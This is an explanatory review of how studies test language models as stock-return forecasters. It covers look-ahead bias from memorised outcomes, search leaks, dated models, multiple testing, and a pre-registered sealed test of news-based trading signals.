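Across all candidates, the trained 30B model scores only about 2 points above the guesser's 33, and the sampling error is also about 2 points, even if the tasks are independent. The model beat momentum by nearly 7 points, so it may have learned something, but the size of its forecasts could account for much of that lead.

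The dates make the trained models' results more credible. The outcomes they were trained on end in December 2023, and the test begins on 1 May 2025, a date set by the release of Qwen3 two days earlier. The other models came out between June and August 2026, so their training data may cover much of the test period. GLM-5.3 scored 28.1 in the last period, which implies an average of about 64 in the first two. Memory of the outcomes would produce such a drop, whereas momentum stayed near 42 throughout.

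The way the study measures returns could also help every model. Returns are measured from the decision day's volume-weighted average price, but the model makes its forecast at that day's close. If the tools show the closing price, part of the return is already known. If prices follow a random walk, trading is steady through the day and 30% of price variance occurs overnight, the gap between the close and the day's average price would alone predict the direction of the one-day return about 69% of the time.

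Training raised the 8B model's score from 24.0 to 47.0, but news contributed little to the improvement, since removing it lowered the score only to 44.3. Most of the gain came from predicting larger moves. The 30B model's typical forecast grew from 18% to 86% of the size of the actual move. Larger forecasts raise this score but would usually raise the MSE as well.

### Why price errors hardly change

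He also reports how much the forecasts reduce squared error compared with a forecast of zero. The last column below converts the result into dollars for a stock whose persistence forecast has an RMSE of 2 dollars.

| Forecast | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio before costs | Out-of-sample $R^2$ | RMSE (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero return (persistence) | – | – | 0 | 2.0000 |
| Category averages | 3.33% | 6.35 | 0.088% | 1.9991 |
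| Category averages and RoBERTa | 3.39% | 6.92 | 0.090% | 1.9991 |
| Category averages and Llama-2 | 3.54% | 6.83 | 0.079% | 1.9992 |

A signal that supports a Sharpe ratio above 6 lowers the RMSE by less than a tenth of a cent. Adding Llama-2 improves the ranking by a statistically significant amount. It also slightly increases the squared error, but that increase is not statistically significant.

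The signal is easier to detect in a portfolio because averaging removes most of the noise. The category portfolio buys about 49 stocks, shorts about 49 others, and earns 0.37% on the first day, or roughly 0.19% per position. If each stock typically moves 3% for unrelated reasons, a gain of 0.19% is too small to detect in any single forecast. If those movements are independent, they shrink to about 0.6% across the whole portfolio, so a gain of 0.37% a day soon becomes detectable.

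Choosing models by their error can discard the useful ones, as with Chronos. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (2025) compares ways of combining news with numerical data on North American stocks. In one set of results, the model that used only news had the lowest MAPE, 1.09, but its long-short portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18. A model that combined both had a MAPE of 1.40 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.64. If these MAPEs measure errors in returns and are ratios rather than percentages, always forecasting a return of zero would give a MAPE of exactly 1, lower than both.

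GPT-4's signal would be just as hard to detect in price errors. Its correlation with the drift is about 0.02, which would lower the RMSE by 0.02%. Even its correlation of 0.09 with the first reaction to overnight news would lower the RMSE by only 0.4%.

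## Tests of whether the model remembers the outcome

A language model trained on text up to the end of 2023 has probably read about many of the price moves in a test on headlines from 2015. If it recalls them, the backtest counts that recall as forecasting. This is the main form of look-ahead bias in language-model studies, though any information from after the forecast date can cause the same bias.

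### How little recall it takes

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past values of stock indices and economic statistics, giving only the name of the series and the date. The model returned the exact level of the S&P 500 for some dates before its October 2023 cutoff. It also recalled the prices of individual stocks, especially for prominent stocks and recent years. They found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

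Telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 did not stop it from using what it had learned about later years. It correctly judged whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in 98.0% of cases after 2010, compared with 97.6% before. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

Even a small amount of recall can look like predictive signal. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact next close on one day in a hundred and repeats the last close on all other days. Its MSE is 1% below that of persistence, the same reduction that a real signal with a correlation of 0.10 would give. A forecaster that recalls the direction of 3.2% of moves and guesses the rest has a hit rate of 51.6%, the same as a real signal with a correlation of 0.05 would give.

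Vague recall also helps. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe it as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome $Y$:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y$$

If remembering the outcome moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward it, the error shrinks to $1-w$ times what it would have been, and the squared error falls by a share of $w(2-w)$. Moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error. For closing prices, a forecast that moves 1% of the way from the last close to the next one has an MSE 2% below that of persistence. That is eight times the reduction from a real signal with a correlation of 0.05.

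Knowledge of the outcome can also affect a model that only labels headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might label it optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crisis might label it negative.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that confident but wrong recall makes forecasts worse than no recall at all. A poor result on old data is therefore no better evidence about forecasting ability than a good one.

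### Leaks through search, selection and survival

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several leaks that affect tests on past events but do not depend on the model's memory.

Systems that search for news with a date filter can still retrieve later information, because web pages change after publication and their sidebars may show current stories. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.24 with clean documents to 0.10 with strongly leaking ones. A forecaster who always answers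 50% scores 0.25.

The ranking of search results can leak information even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Company accounts have a similar problem. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

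Selecting test cases after their outcomes are known can also give away the answer. For example, a 2025 test could include a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 only because she had already died. Guo and colleagues also used the outcome to select cases, keeping only forecasting tasks where the evidence supported the later price move.

Survivorship bias arises when a sample leaves out companies that failed. Suppose 5 of 100 companies go bankrupt and lose all their value, while the other 95 gain 10%. The average return is 4.5%, but a researcher who starts from today's list of companies calculates 10%. This makes a model that tends to predict gains look better than it is. It may also understate the returns of a strategy that shorts companies with bad news, because the sample lacks its most profitable trades.

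A model's stated training cutoff is only approximate. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that the current month was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a Biden–Xi meeting. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the start of the test period. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of GPT-4, a three-month gap would remove the period with the highest Sharpe ratio, 6.54, but keep 2022, when the ratio was 3.68.

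Dehkordi and colleagues cite Ludwig and co-authors, who argue that a language model is valid for prediction only if its training data exclude the test period. Outsiders can rarely verify this because most developers do not disclose their training data.

### Measuring recall for each headline

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first posted in December 2025, tests whether a model's memory of outcomes strengthens the predictive signal it finds in headlines. The researchers repeated Lopez-Lira and Tang's exercise with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff. Their main sample has 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies, all from 2012 to 2023, so the model's training data may include the outcomes.

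For each headline, they also gave the model a question without any news. It contained only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the next trading day's date, and asked whether the stock had closed up or down. The permitted answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could calculate a recall score:

$$R = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

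A score near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a score near 0 means it answers "unknown". Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company and the date.

The average score was 0.41, with a peak of 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the cutoff, no score exceeded 0.0001.

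A high score shows only that the model is confident. To check whether it is also accurate, the researchers used $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$ alone to predict the next day's return. This difference did predict returns, with a t-statistic of 3.53, but the implied correlation is only about 0.03, so the model's recollections were little better than chance on average. The headline signal's own correlation with returns is also small, below 0.05, so even poor recall can account for part of that correlation.

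The main test adds the recall score to the return regression:

$$r_{i,t+1} = a_i + b_t + \varphi x_{i,t} + \eta R_{i,t+1} + \delta\, x_{i,t} R_{i,t+1} + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

Here $x$ is the headline signal, coded 1, 0 or −1 as in the original study. If recall contributes to the forecasts, the signal should forecast better where recall is high, making $\delta$ positive. The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64.

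| Recall score | Extra next-day return for a one-step better headline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141% |
| 0.41 (average) | 0.208% |
| 1 | 0.303% |

Without the recall terms, the effect was 0.21%. Setting recall to zero removes about a third of it.

### What the remaining 0.141% establishes

The remaining effect has a t-statistic of 7.55, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It implies a gap in returns of 0.28 percentage points between stocks with good and bad headlines, before trading costs. The correlation with returns is about 0.03, which would lower the RMSE for a 100-dollar stock with 2% daily volatility by about a tenth of a cent.

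The estimate does not rule out recall in these cases, because details in a headline can trigger recall when a company name and a date do not. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note more generally that any test of recall sets only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

The recall score may also reflect factors other than recall. The researchers assume that the score is unrelated to the size of surprises and to how strongly news truly predicts returns. Yet the scores peaked in 2020, when markets were unusually volatile and each piece of news may have moved prices more. In that case, the test would overstate the role of memory by including some of the effect of volatility. If high scores belong mostly to prominent companies, whose stocks drift less after news, the test would understate the role of memory.

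The headlines from 2024 were meant as a control, since the model could not recall their outcomes. In that sample, the interaction between the signal and the recall score was no longer significant (t = 1.06), which the researchers interpret as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result. But the estimate hardly shrank, since a rise of one standard deviation in the recall score increased the signal's effect by 0.067 percentage points before the cutoff and by about 0.058 after it. The second estimate is insignificant mainly because the 2024 sample is only a twelfth as large. It is too imprecise to prove that the score measures something other than memory, but it gives little support to the view that the score does measure memory.

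The same doubt applies to a second application, in which the researchers used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending and again asked the model to recall the outcome without the text. For quarters after the cutoff, when the model had no outcomes to recall, the answer probabilities alone still predicted spending (t-statistic 2.98). This regression compared companies within an industry, so tiny differences in the probabilities may have reflected which companies usually invest more.

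The study's best evidence for a real signal comes from 2024, after the cutoff, when a headline rated one step better predicted a 0.436% higher next-day return, with a t-statistic of 6.47. That is about three times the 0.141% estimate, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Look-ahead bias would make the signal weaker after the cutoff, so its strength must also vary for other reasons. The 0.141% is therefore an estimate for one model, news source and period, not a general measure of what headlines predict without recall.

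### Models trained only on earlier text

A model cannot recall events from after the last text it was trained on. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, on text from before 2000, then updated them with each year's new text to produce a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks, they asked each ChronoBERT version to complete a sentence about who became president after a given election. No version named a first-term president elected after its cutoff.

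They then converted Dow Jones headlines into embeddings and used a regression, fitted only to earlier months, to predict the next day's return. For each year's headlines, they used the model version from the previous year. The table shows the results for long-short portfolios of the top and bottom tenths of stocks from 2008 to July 2023, before trading costs.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
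|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | December 2023 | 8 billion | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | Year before the headline | 149 million | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | Year before the headline | 124 million | 4.48 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 110 million | 4.18 |
| StoriesLM | December 1963 | 110 million | 3.42 |

Memory of the outcomes cannot explain StoriesLM's Sharpe ratio of 3.42, because the model's training text ends 44 years before the test begins.

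He et al. conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task, because ChronoBERT did almost as well as Llama. But Llama is more than fifty times larger, so the comparison combines the effects of memory and model quality. The test of the difference implies a margin of error of about 0.4, so Llama's true advantage could be as large as 0.5.

Forecasting with a regression on embeddings may also limit the benefit of recall. A prompted model can answer from memory, but a regression fitted to earlier months can use a memorised outcome only if the embeddings encode memorised gains in a consistent way. Embeddings can still contain memorised information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that the embeddings of unfinished sentences containing only a statistic's name and a date helped predict inflation and unemployment.

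Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, avoid the difference in size by comparing earlier and later versions of the same model. They trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned to follow instructions from example questions and answers. Modern models might introduce later knowledge into such examples, so the researchers allowed only basic connecting words and words from documents from the model's cutoff year.

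The test covered 61,290 company-days of headlines from 2014 to 2024. In one version, the previous year's model scored each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model scored all of them, including those whose outcomes could have been in its training data. The table also includes PIT-4B, a series of 4-billion-parameter models with successive training cutoff dates, from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026). The effects are in basis points of next-day return per standard deviation of the signal.

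| Model | Effect, previous year's model | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, previous year's model | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

For DatedGPT, access to later text raised the effect by 4.7 basis points, or 17%. Some of that increase could come from better reading comprehension, since the later versions also score slightly higher on general language tests.

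Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is the extra return associated with the difference between the 2024 model's score and the earlier model's score. This premium can be positive even if the 2024 model remembers nothing. If two equally good models make different mistakes when reading a headline, the second score adds information to the first, and the difference between the scores will help predict returns. The 4.7 basis points are a better guide to the size of the bias.

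Dated models are still weak. The 2024 version of DatedGPT answers 23.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. Kelly and colleagues narrowed the gap with unrestricted models by training PIT-4B on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It averages 58.1% on seven common-sense tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size.

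In their own test, on monthly returns from 2014 to May 2020, portfolios based on PIT-4B had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with roughly 0.7 for ChronoGPT. Versions of PIT-4B trained on the full period did no better than the versions with dated training cutoffs. With about six years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of around 0.4, so neither comparison is precise.

### Estimating the leak and adjusting the score

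Researchers cannot retrain a commercial model with an earlier cutoff, so they often compare its scores before and after the cutoff and treat any drop as evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed in August 2026 that this comparison is misleading. They gave five leading models yes-or-no questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the training data could not include the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by enough to count as leakage under this test.

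They attribute this to recency. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts get worse with time even if it has memorised nothing. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate recency from leakage, however many questions a researcher collects. An outside reference is needed, and they propose two.

The first is the cutoff date itself. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the error at that date indicates a leak. The second is a control model that could not have memorised any of the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. If $\Delta$ is the rise in a model's average error from before the cutoff to after it, the estimated leak is

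$$B = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.21 over the same dates. The leak is then 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the model's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17.

To validate the method, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64. The Brier score of the copy trained with the outcomes did not improve on questions without documents, but it improved by about 0.01 with a single document and by 0.063 with 64.

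The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with the leak and 0.012 for the copy without it. The method therefore detected the leak and its date but overstated its size, since the true average benefit per question was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to favour "no", which made its later forecasts worse and the jump larger. Subtracting the whole jump from the score would have corrected too much.

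Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on only 60 questions before that date and 339 after. In a separate test with a matched control, five models whose scores seemed to drop showed no significant leak after adjustment. That test could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.10.

A stock study would need much greater precision, because a real signal with a correlation of 0.05 improves the Brier score of an up-or-down forecast by only about 0.0004. Stock forecasts that stay close to 50% would produce less noise than the forecasts on these questions, but Zhang and Stadie did not test the method on returns.

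### What each remedy costs

Testing after the cutoff rules out memorised outcomes with the fewest assumptions, but it leaves little data. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the standard error of the headline effect was 0.017 percentage points for the twelve years before the cutoff and 0.067 for the year after it. With the larger error, a true effect of 0.141% would have an expected t-statistic of about 2.1 after one year. An 80% chance of a significant result would require about 1.8 years of headlines. The newest model in Wang's trading study has a cutoff of June 2026, so by early December it had about five months of usable data, or less with a safety gap after the cutoff. Testing after the cutoff also doesn't prevent leaks through search results or the selection of companies.

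Dated models make a decade or more of headlines usable, but they are lower in quality and need a lot of computing. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip. The results show whether headlines contain a signal that some language model can find, but not whether a particular commercial model is forecasting or remembering.

Statistical correction keeps the full sample and the original model, but its result depends on assumptions that researchers can only partly check. The recall test also needs the model's answer probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Zhang and Stadie's method depends heavily on the choice of control model. They found no significant leak in their main model with a well-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 instead. Hiding company names takes less work than these remedies,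 but models can often identify the company anyway.

For a commercial model, the result after the cutoff should therefore count most, with a recall-adjusted estimate from the longer period as support. Researchers studying closing prices can also run a much simpler check, following Lopez-Lira and colleagues, by giving the model only the company's name and the date and asking for the price. If the model comes within 1% or 2% of the actual close across many dates without recent prices or news, it is recalling the price. A large error is less conclusive, because the headlines in the real test may trigger a memory that the simpler question did not.

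## Pre-registered and live tests

A study can report a signal that doesn't exist even if it matches headlines to prices correctly and uses a model that hasn't memorized the outcomes. Researchers usually try several prompts, drop some kinds of news, compare holding periods, and report the version that worked best. If they try enough versions, the best one will look good by luck.

### How trying many versions creates a signal

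Suppose a researcher tests every combination of five prompts, four news filters and three holding periods, and none of the 60 versions has predictive value. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Over one year of daily returns, the annualized Sharpe ratio roughly equals the t-statistic of the mean return, so the best of the 60 should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3.

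| Worthless versions tried | Chance that at least one is significant | Expected best Sharpe ratio over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 60 | 95% | 2.3 |
| 545 | almost 100% | 3.1 |

Versions of one strategy usually overlap, which lowers these figures but leaves them well above zero.

An exploratory part of *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* shows the effect on real data. Dehkordi and colleagues searched 75 combinations of a model and a condition, such as the type or timing of the news, for those in which the model's reading of pre-market news predicted the price move after the open. A combination passed if its t-statistic was at least 1 in each of two quarters of 2025 and at least 2 over both together. Eight passed, and trading them would have earned Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in the second quarter. On data from 2026, five of the eight changed sign, and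 every trading version lost money after costs. Only about one combination would have passed by chance if all 75 had been independent and had no predictive power, but they shared models and trading days, so the same run of luck could have made several pass.

Readers can't account for failed versions that nobody reports. One project used a language model to invent formulas for predicting returns and released a catalogue of 1,837. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) found that the catalogue left out every formula that had failed on later data, so its perfect record is not evidence that the formulas predict returns. In a separate pool that kept the failures, 252 of 923 formulas had negative correlations with returns, and simple rules that involved no training also had positive correlations.

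### What a plan, sealed data and a deflated Sharpe ratio correct

Pre-registration means writing down the hypotheses, the data and the tests before seeing the results. It stops researchers from changing their hypotheses to fit the results, and it makes failures visible. A plan can still contain many hypotheses, so researchers also adjust their p-values. Holm's method, for example, multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, the next by four, and so on.

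Sealed test data are outcomes that nobody looks at while choosing the model, the prompt or the filter. Choices made on earlier data can't inflate the result on sealed data, as long as the researchers test on it only once. If they get a poor result and then change the prompt and retest on the same data, they have used that data to choose the prompt, and the new result can be inflated.

The sealed period should also come after the data used for selection. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports on AI agents that ranked futures contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, the agents' rank correlations were more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen validation days than on private test data. The gaps were smaller with validation in date order.

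The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for a search that has already happened. It replaces the usual benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless trials should reach:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the estimated daily Sharpe ratio, about $1/(T-1)$ over $T$ days, $\gamma$ is 0.577, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If returns are normally distributed, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

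$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{SR-SR_0}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

A value above 0.95 corresponds to significance at the 5% level.

Dehkordi and colleagues logged 545 trials and tested on 139 days. These figures give a bracket of about 3.08 and a $\sqrt{V}$ of about 0.085, so $SR_0$ is 0.26 a day, or 4.2 a year. To reach a DSR of 0.95, a strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 6.7. The strategy that Lopez-Lira and Tang built on GPT-4's scores would fall far short, with a ratio of 2.97 before costs.

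That is a strict standard for a sealed test, because most of the 545 trials used data from 2025 and could not have inflated a result from 2026. A high Sharpe ratio with a low DSR would therefore be inconclusive, but costs alone were enough to decide almost every case.

None of these methods detects a mistimed headline or a memorised outcome, and many studies still lack more basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of language models that trade in historical, simulated or live markets. Only 50 reported a chronological data split, and only 47 reported trading costs.

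### The design of *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*

Dehkordi and colleagues combined all of these methods in one test of news about S&P 500 stocks. They used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The main one, Laya-Fin, is an open model they trained further on news and returns. They compared it with three commercial models, d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0.

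| Period | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | July 2024 – June 2025 | Train Laya-Fin |
| First validation quarter | July – September 2025 | Search for filters and thresholds |
| Second validation quarter | October – December 2025 | Confirm and make the final selection |
| Test | January – July 2026 | Unseal once |

At 09:15 on each trading day, a model received the news published about a company since the previous close. Software had removed names, tickers, people, dates and every mention of a price move. The model then gave probabilities for nine answers about how the stock would do against the market and its sector over five days, from a very large fall to a very large rise. The forecast is the average of the nine moves, weighted by their probabilities:

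$$\hat N = \sum_{k=1}^{9} p_k m_k$$

The moves $m_k$ are in units of the stock's typical daily move. If a model assigns a 60% probability to no change, 30% to a rise of 0.75 and 10% to a rise of 1.5, the forecast is a rise of 0.375 typical daily moves.

The researchers wrote the plan on 24 October 2026, before they computed any returns or model outputs. Four days later they recorded a hash of the plan and the analysis code. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone edits the files. A software lock released the 2026 outcomes only after checking the hash, and it logged every access.

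They wrote the plan after the test period had ended, so readers have to rely on the lock and the logs for assurance that the test data stayed sealed. Five of them had also worked on the earlier event study by Kargarzadeh and colleagues, and had seen average reactions to news from a period that included early 2026. A plan registered before the test period began would be stronger evidence.

### A validated signal that shrank

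Laya-Fin's information coefficient was 0.020 in the sealed test, with a t-statistic of 1.7. It had been 0.055 in the first validation quarter and 0.065 in the second.

The table splits the test result at the market's open. All moves exclude those of the market and the stock's sector.

| Model | Second validation quarter, close to close | Test, close to close | Test, overnight | Test, after the open |
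|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Laya without further training | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| d1-ultra | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |

Selection should account for part of Laya-Fin's fall from 0.065 to 0.020. The researchers chose the model because it had the highest coefficient among the eligible models in the second validation quarter, and the top model in such a comparison has usually benefited from luck. The fall is about two standard errors, so it could reflect mostly luck in late 2025, a real weakening in 2026, or both.

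The validation result most relevant to a trader was the correlation between Laya-Fin's forecasts and the move after the open, which someone could have traded. It was 0.054 (t = 2.9) in the second validation quarter but fell to 0.010 in the test.

The commercial models' readings were positively related to the overnight move, with coefficients of 0.074 to 0.077, but had almost no relation to the move after the open. The overnight result is only partly a forecast, because premarket trading starts at 04:00 and some of the move had already happened when the models received the news at 09:15. For d1-ultra, the overnight coefficient was 0.115 when the latest article had appeared after 08:00 and an insignificant 0.024 when it had appeared before 04:00.

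The result doesn't contradict the small drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found after the open, a correlation of roughly 0.02 that came mostly from smaller companies. The 95% interval for Laya-Fin's coefficient after the open is −0.014 to 0.037, and the commercial models' estimates are about equally precise. A seven-month test on large stocks could easily miss a correlation that small.

None of the five main hypotheses passed. The one that came nearest involved forecasts made after the market closed, when the models were also given the day's price move and assessed whether it was too small or too large for the news. Adding this assessment to other information improved forecasts for the following week with a p-value of 0.054, or 0.27 after Holm's correction for multiple tests. Stocks that d1-ultra labelled as having reacted too little didn't catch up in the next 20 trading days.

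Dehkordi and colleagues also measured how much of each stock's own daily movement the news could explain. The out-of-sample $R^2$ was 0.28% using d1-ultra's reading of pre-open news, which would lower the RMSE by 0.14% compared with a forecast of no change. Adding news from the rest of the day, which a real forecast could not use, raised the $R^2$ to 0.82%.

After unsealing the data, the researchers found that the signal was concentrated on days with scheduled earnings reports. Laya-Fin's coefficient on those days did not shrink over the three periods (0.125, 0.106 and 0.134). The pattern is post hoc, but it held in every period, unlike most of the other exploratory results. A trader could gain little from it, since d1-ultra's coefficient on those days was 0.238 overnight and only 0.034 after the open.

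### The strategies after costs

The planned strategies were long-short portfolios hedged against the market. The table shows four of the strategies based on Laya-Fin. The break-even cost is the cost per purchase or sale at which a strategy's profit falls to zero.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio before costs | After 10 basis points per trade | Break-even cost (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at the open, exit at the close | 0.35 | −6.03 | 0.5 |
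| Most confident forecasts only, exit at the next day's close | 1.88 | −0.38 | 8.3 |
| Trade the gap between the forecast and the move so far, hold about a week | 0.61 | −1.98 | 2.4 |
| Trade only stocks that the model says have misreacted | 1.69 | 1.50 | 85.1 |

The strategy in the top row traded 4.36 dollars a day for each dollar of capital, so a trading cost of 10 basis points took about 0.44% of the capital every day. High turnover explains the very poor results after costs, but the strategies were unremarkable before costs too. Each was compared with 100 random strategies that traded on the same news events, and none beat as many as 95 of them.

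Only the strategy in the bottom row made money after costs. It held one long and one short position on a few days, and its Sharpe ratio of 1.50 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.1, which would have failed an ordinary significance test even without a correction for the 545 trials. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which includes that correction, was 0.024, the highest in the study.

### Masking hid the names but not the companies

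Company masking is meant to stop a model from recalling what happened to a stock. Dehkordi and colleagues tested this by showing models 400 masked news summaries, each with four possible companies from the same sector and size group. The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, and the open Laya model did so in 32%. Guessing only from how often each company appears in the news would have been right 28% of the time.

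A drug approval or a store count can identify a company as surely as its name. The researchers had set a limit of 40% in their plan, and every commercial model exceeded it. They kept three of these models for comparison anyway and disclosed that the models had exceeded the limit.

Identifying the company helps a model only if it has also memorized the price move, and some models have memorized many such moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves.

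Memorisation probably did not produce the overnight result in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. Restoring the company names barely changed d1-ultra's coefficient for the whole day, from 0.026 to 0.029 on a subsample. Laya, which hardly recognised the companies, also matched the overnight move but not the move after the open. A model that had memorised closing prices should have had some success after the open too. This evidence is indirect, and the models' training data may include the test period, because all the decision models were released in September or October 2026, after the sample ended.

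The study is also limited to large US stocks over seven months and news from a single feed, and the researchers trained Laya-Fin only once. Two authors work for the company that sells the news feed, and a third works for the company that prepared the data. They would have a commercial interest in finding a signal, which makes a negative result somewhat more credible.

A forward test should show whether the models rely on memory. On 29 October 2026, the researchers registered seven hypotheses for news published from 22 October onwards, when all the models had already been released. The test will run for at least three months, including the earnings season of January and February 2027, and has no results yet.

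### A price-only signal that replicated and then vanished

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) used a similar design without news, on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. One part of the study tested whether Kronos, a model trained on more than 12 billion financial price records, could forecast the next day's return. Each market has only one series, so the information coefficient here is a correlation across days.

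| Data | Nasdaq-100 sessions | Nasdaq-100 coefficient | S&P 500 sessions | S&P 500 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, 2023–2024 | – | 0.133 | – | – |
| Blind test, January 2025 to spring 2026 | 349 | 0.116 | 332 | 0.034 |
| Hold-out, spring to October 2026 | 119 | −0.008 | 136 | 0.228 |

The Nasdaq signal replicated on blind data with a p-value of 0.015, but it failed the trading test that the plan also required. Following the forecasts earned $4,682 on one small contract, while holding the contract earned $13,587. The correlation disappeared on the hold-out data.

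The hold-out is too short to prove that the signal was false. With 119 sessions, the standard error is about 0.09, so the drop from 0.116 to −0.008 is only slightly larger than one standard error. The S&P 500 column is better evidence that the signal arose by chance. The two indices usually move together, so a model that could forecast one should have some success forecasting the other. Instead, each signal appeared in the period when the other was weak or absent.

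Upadhyay's plan had named the Nasdaq as the main market, so the paper reports the S&P 500 hold-out result (p = 0.004) without claiming it as a success. In another study, that result might have been presented as the main finding.

The same study tested five other models on price moves over 5 to 120 minutes, and none of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market had a lower MAE than a no-change forecast. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but the no-change forecast had a higher correlation.

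Upadhyay also found that a rank correlation can be misleading if researchers calculate it across different times within one day. A rule that always predicts a return to the recent average price scored 0.35 on 30-minute moves. The rule still scored 0.33 when Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction. A price that is high compared with the rest of the day is likely to come before a fall because the comparison includes later prices. Ranking different stocks at the same moment avoids this problem.

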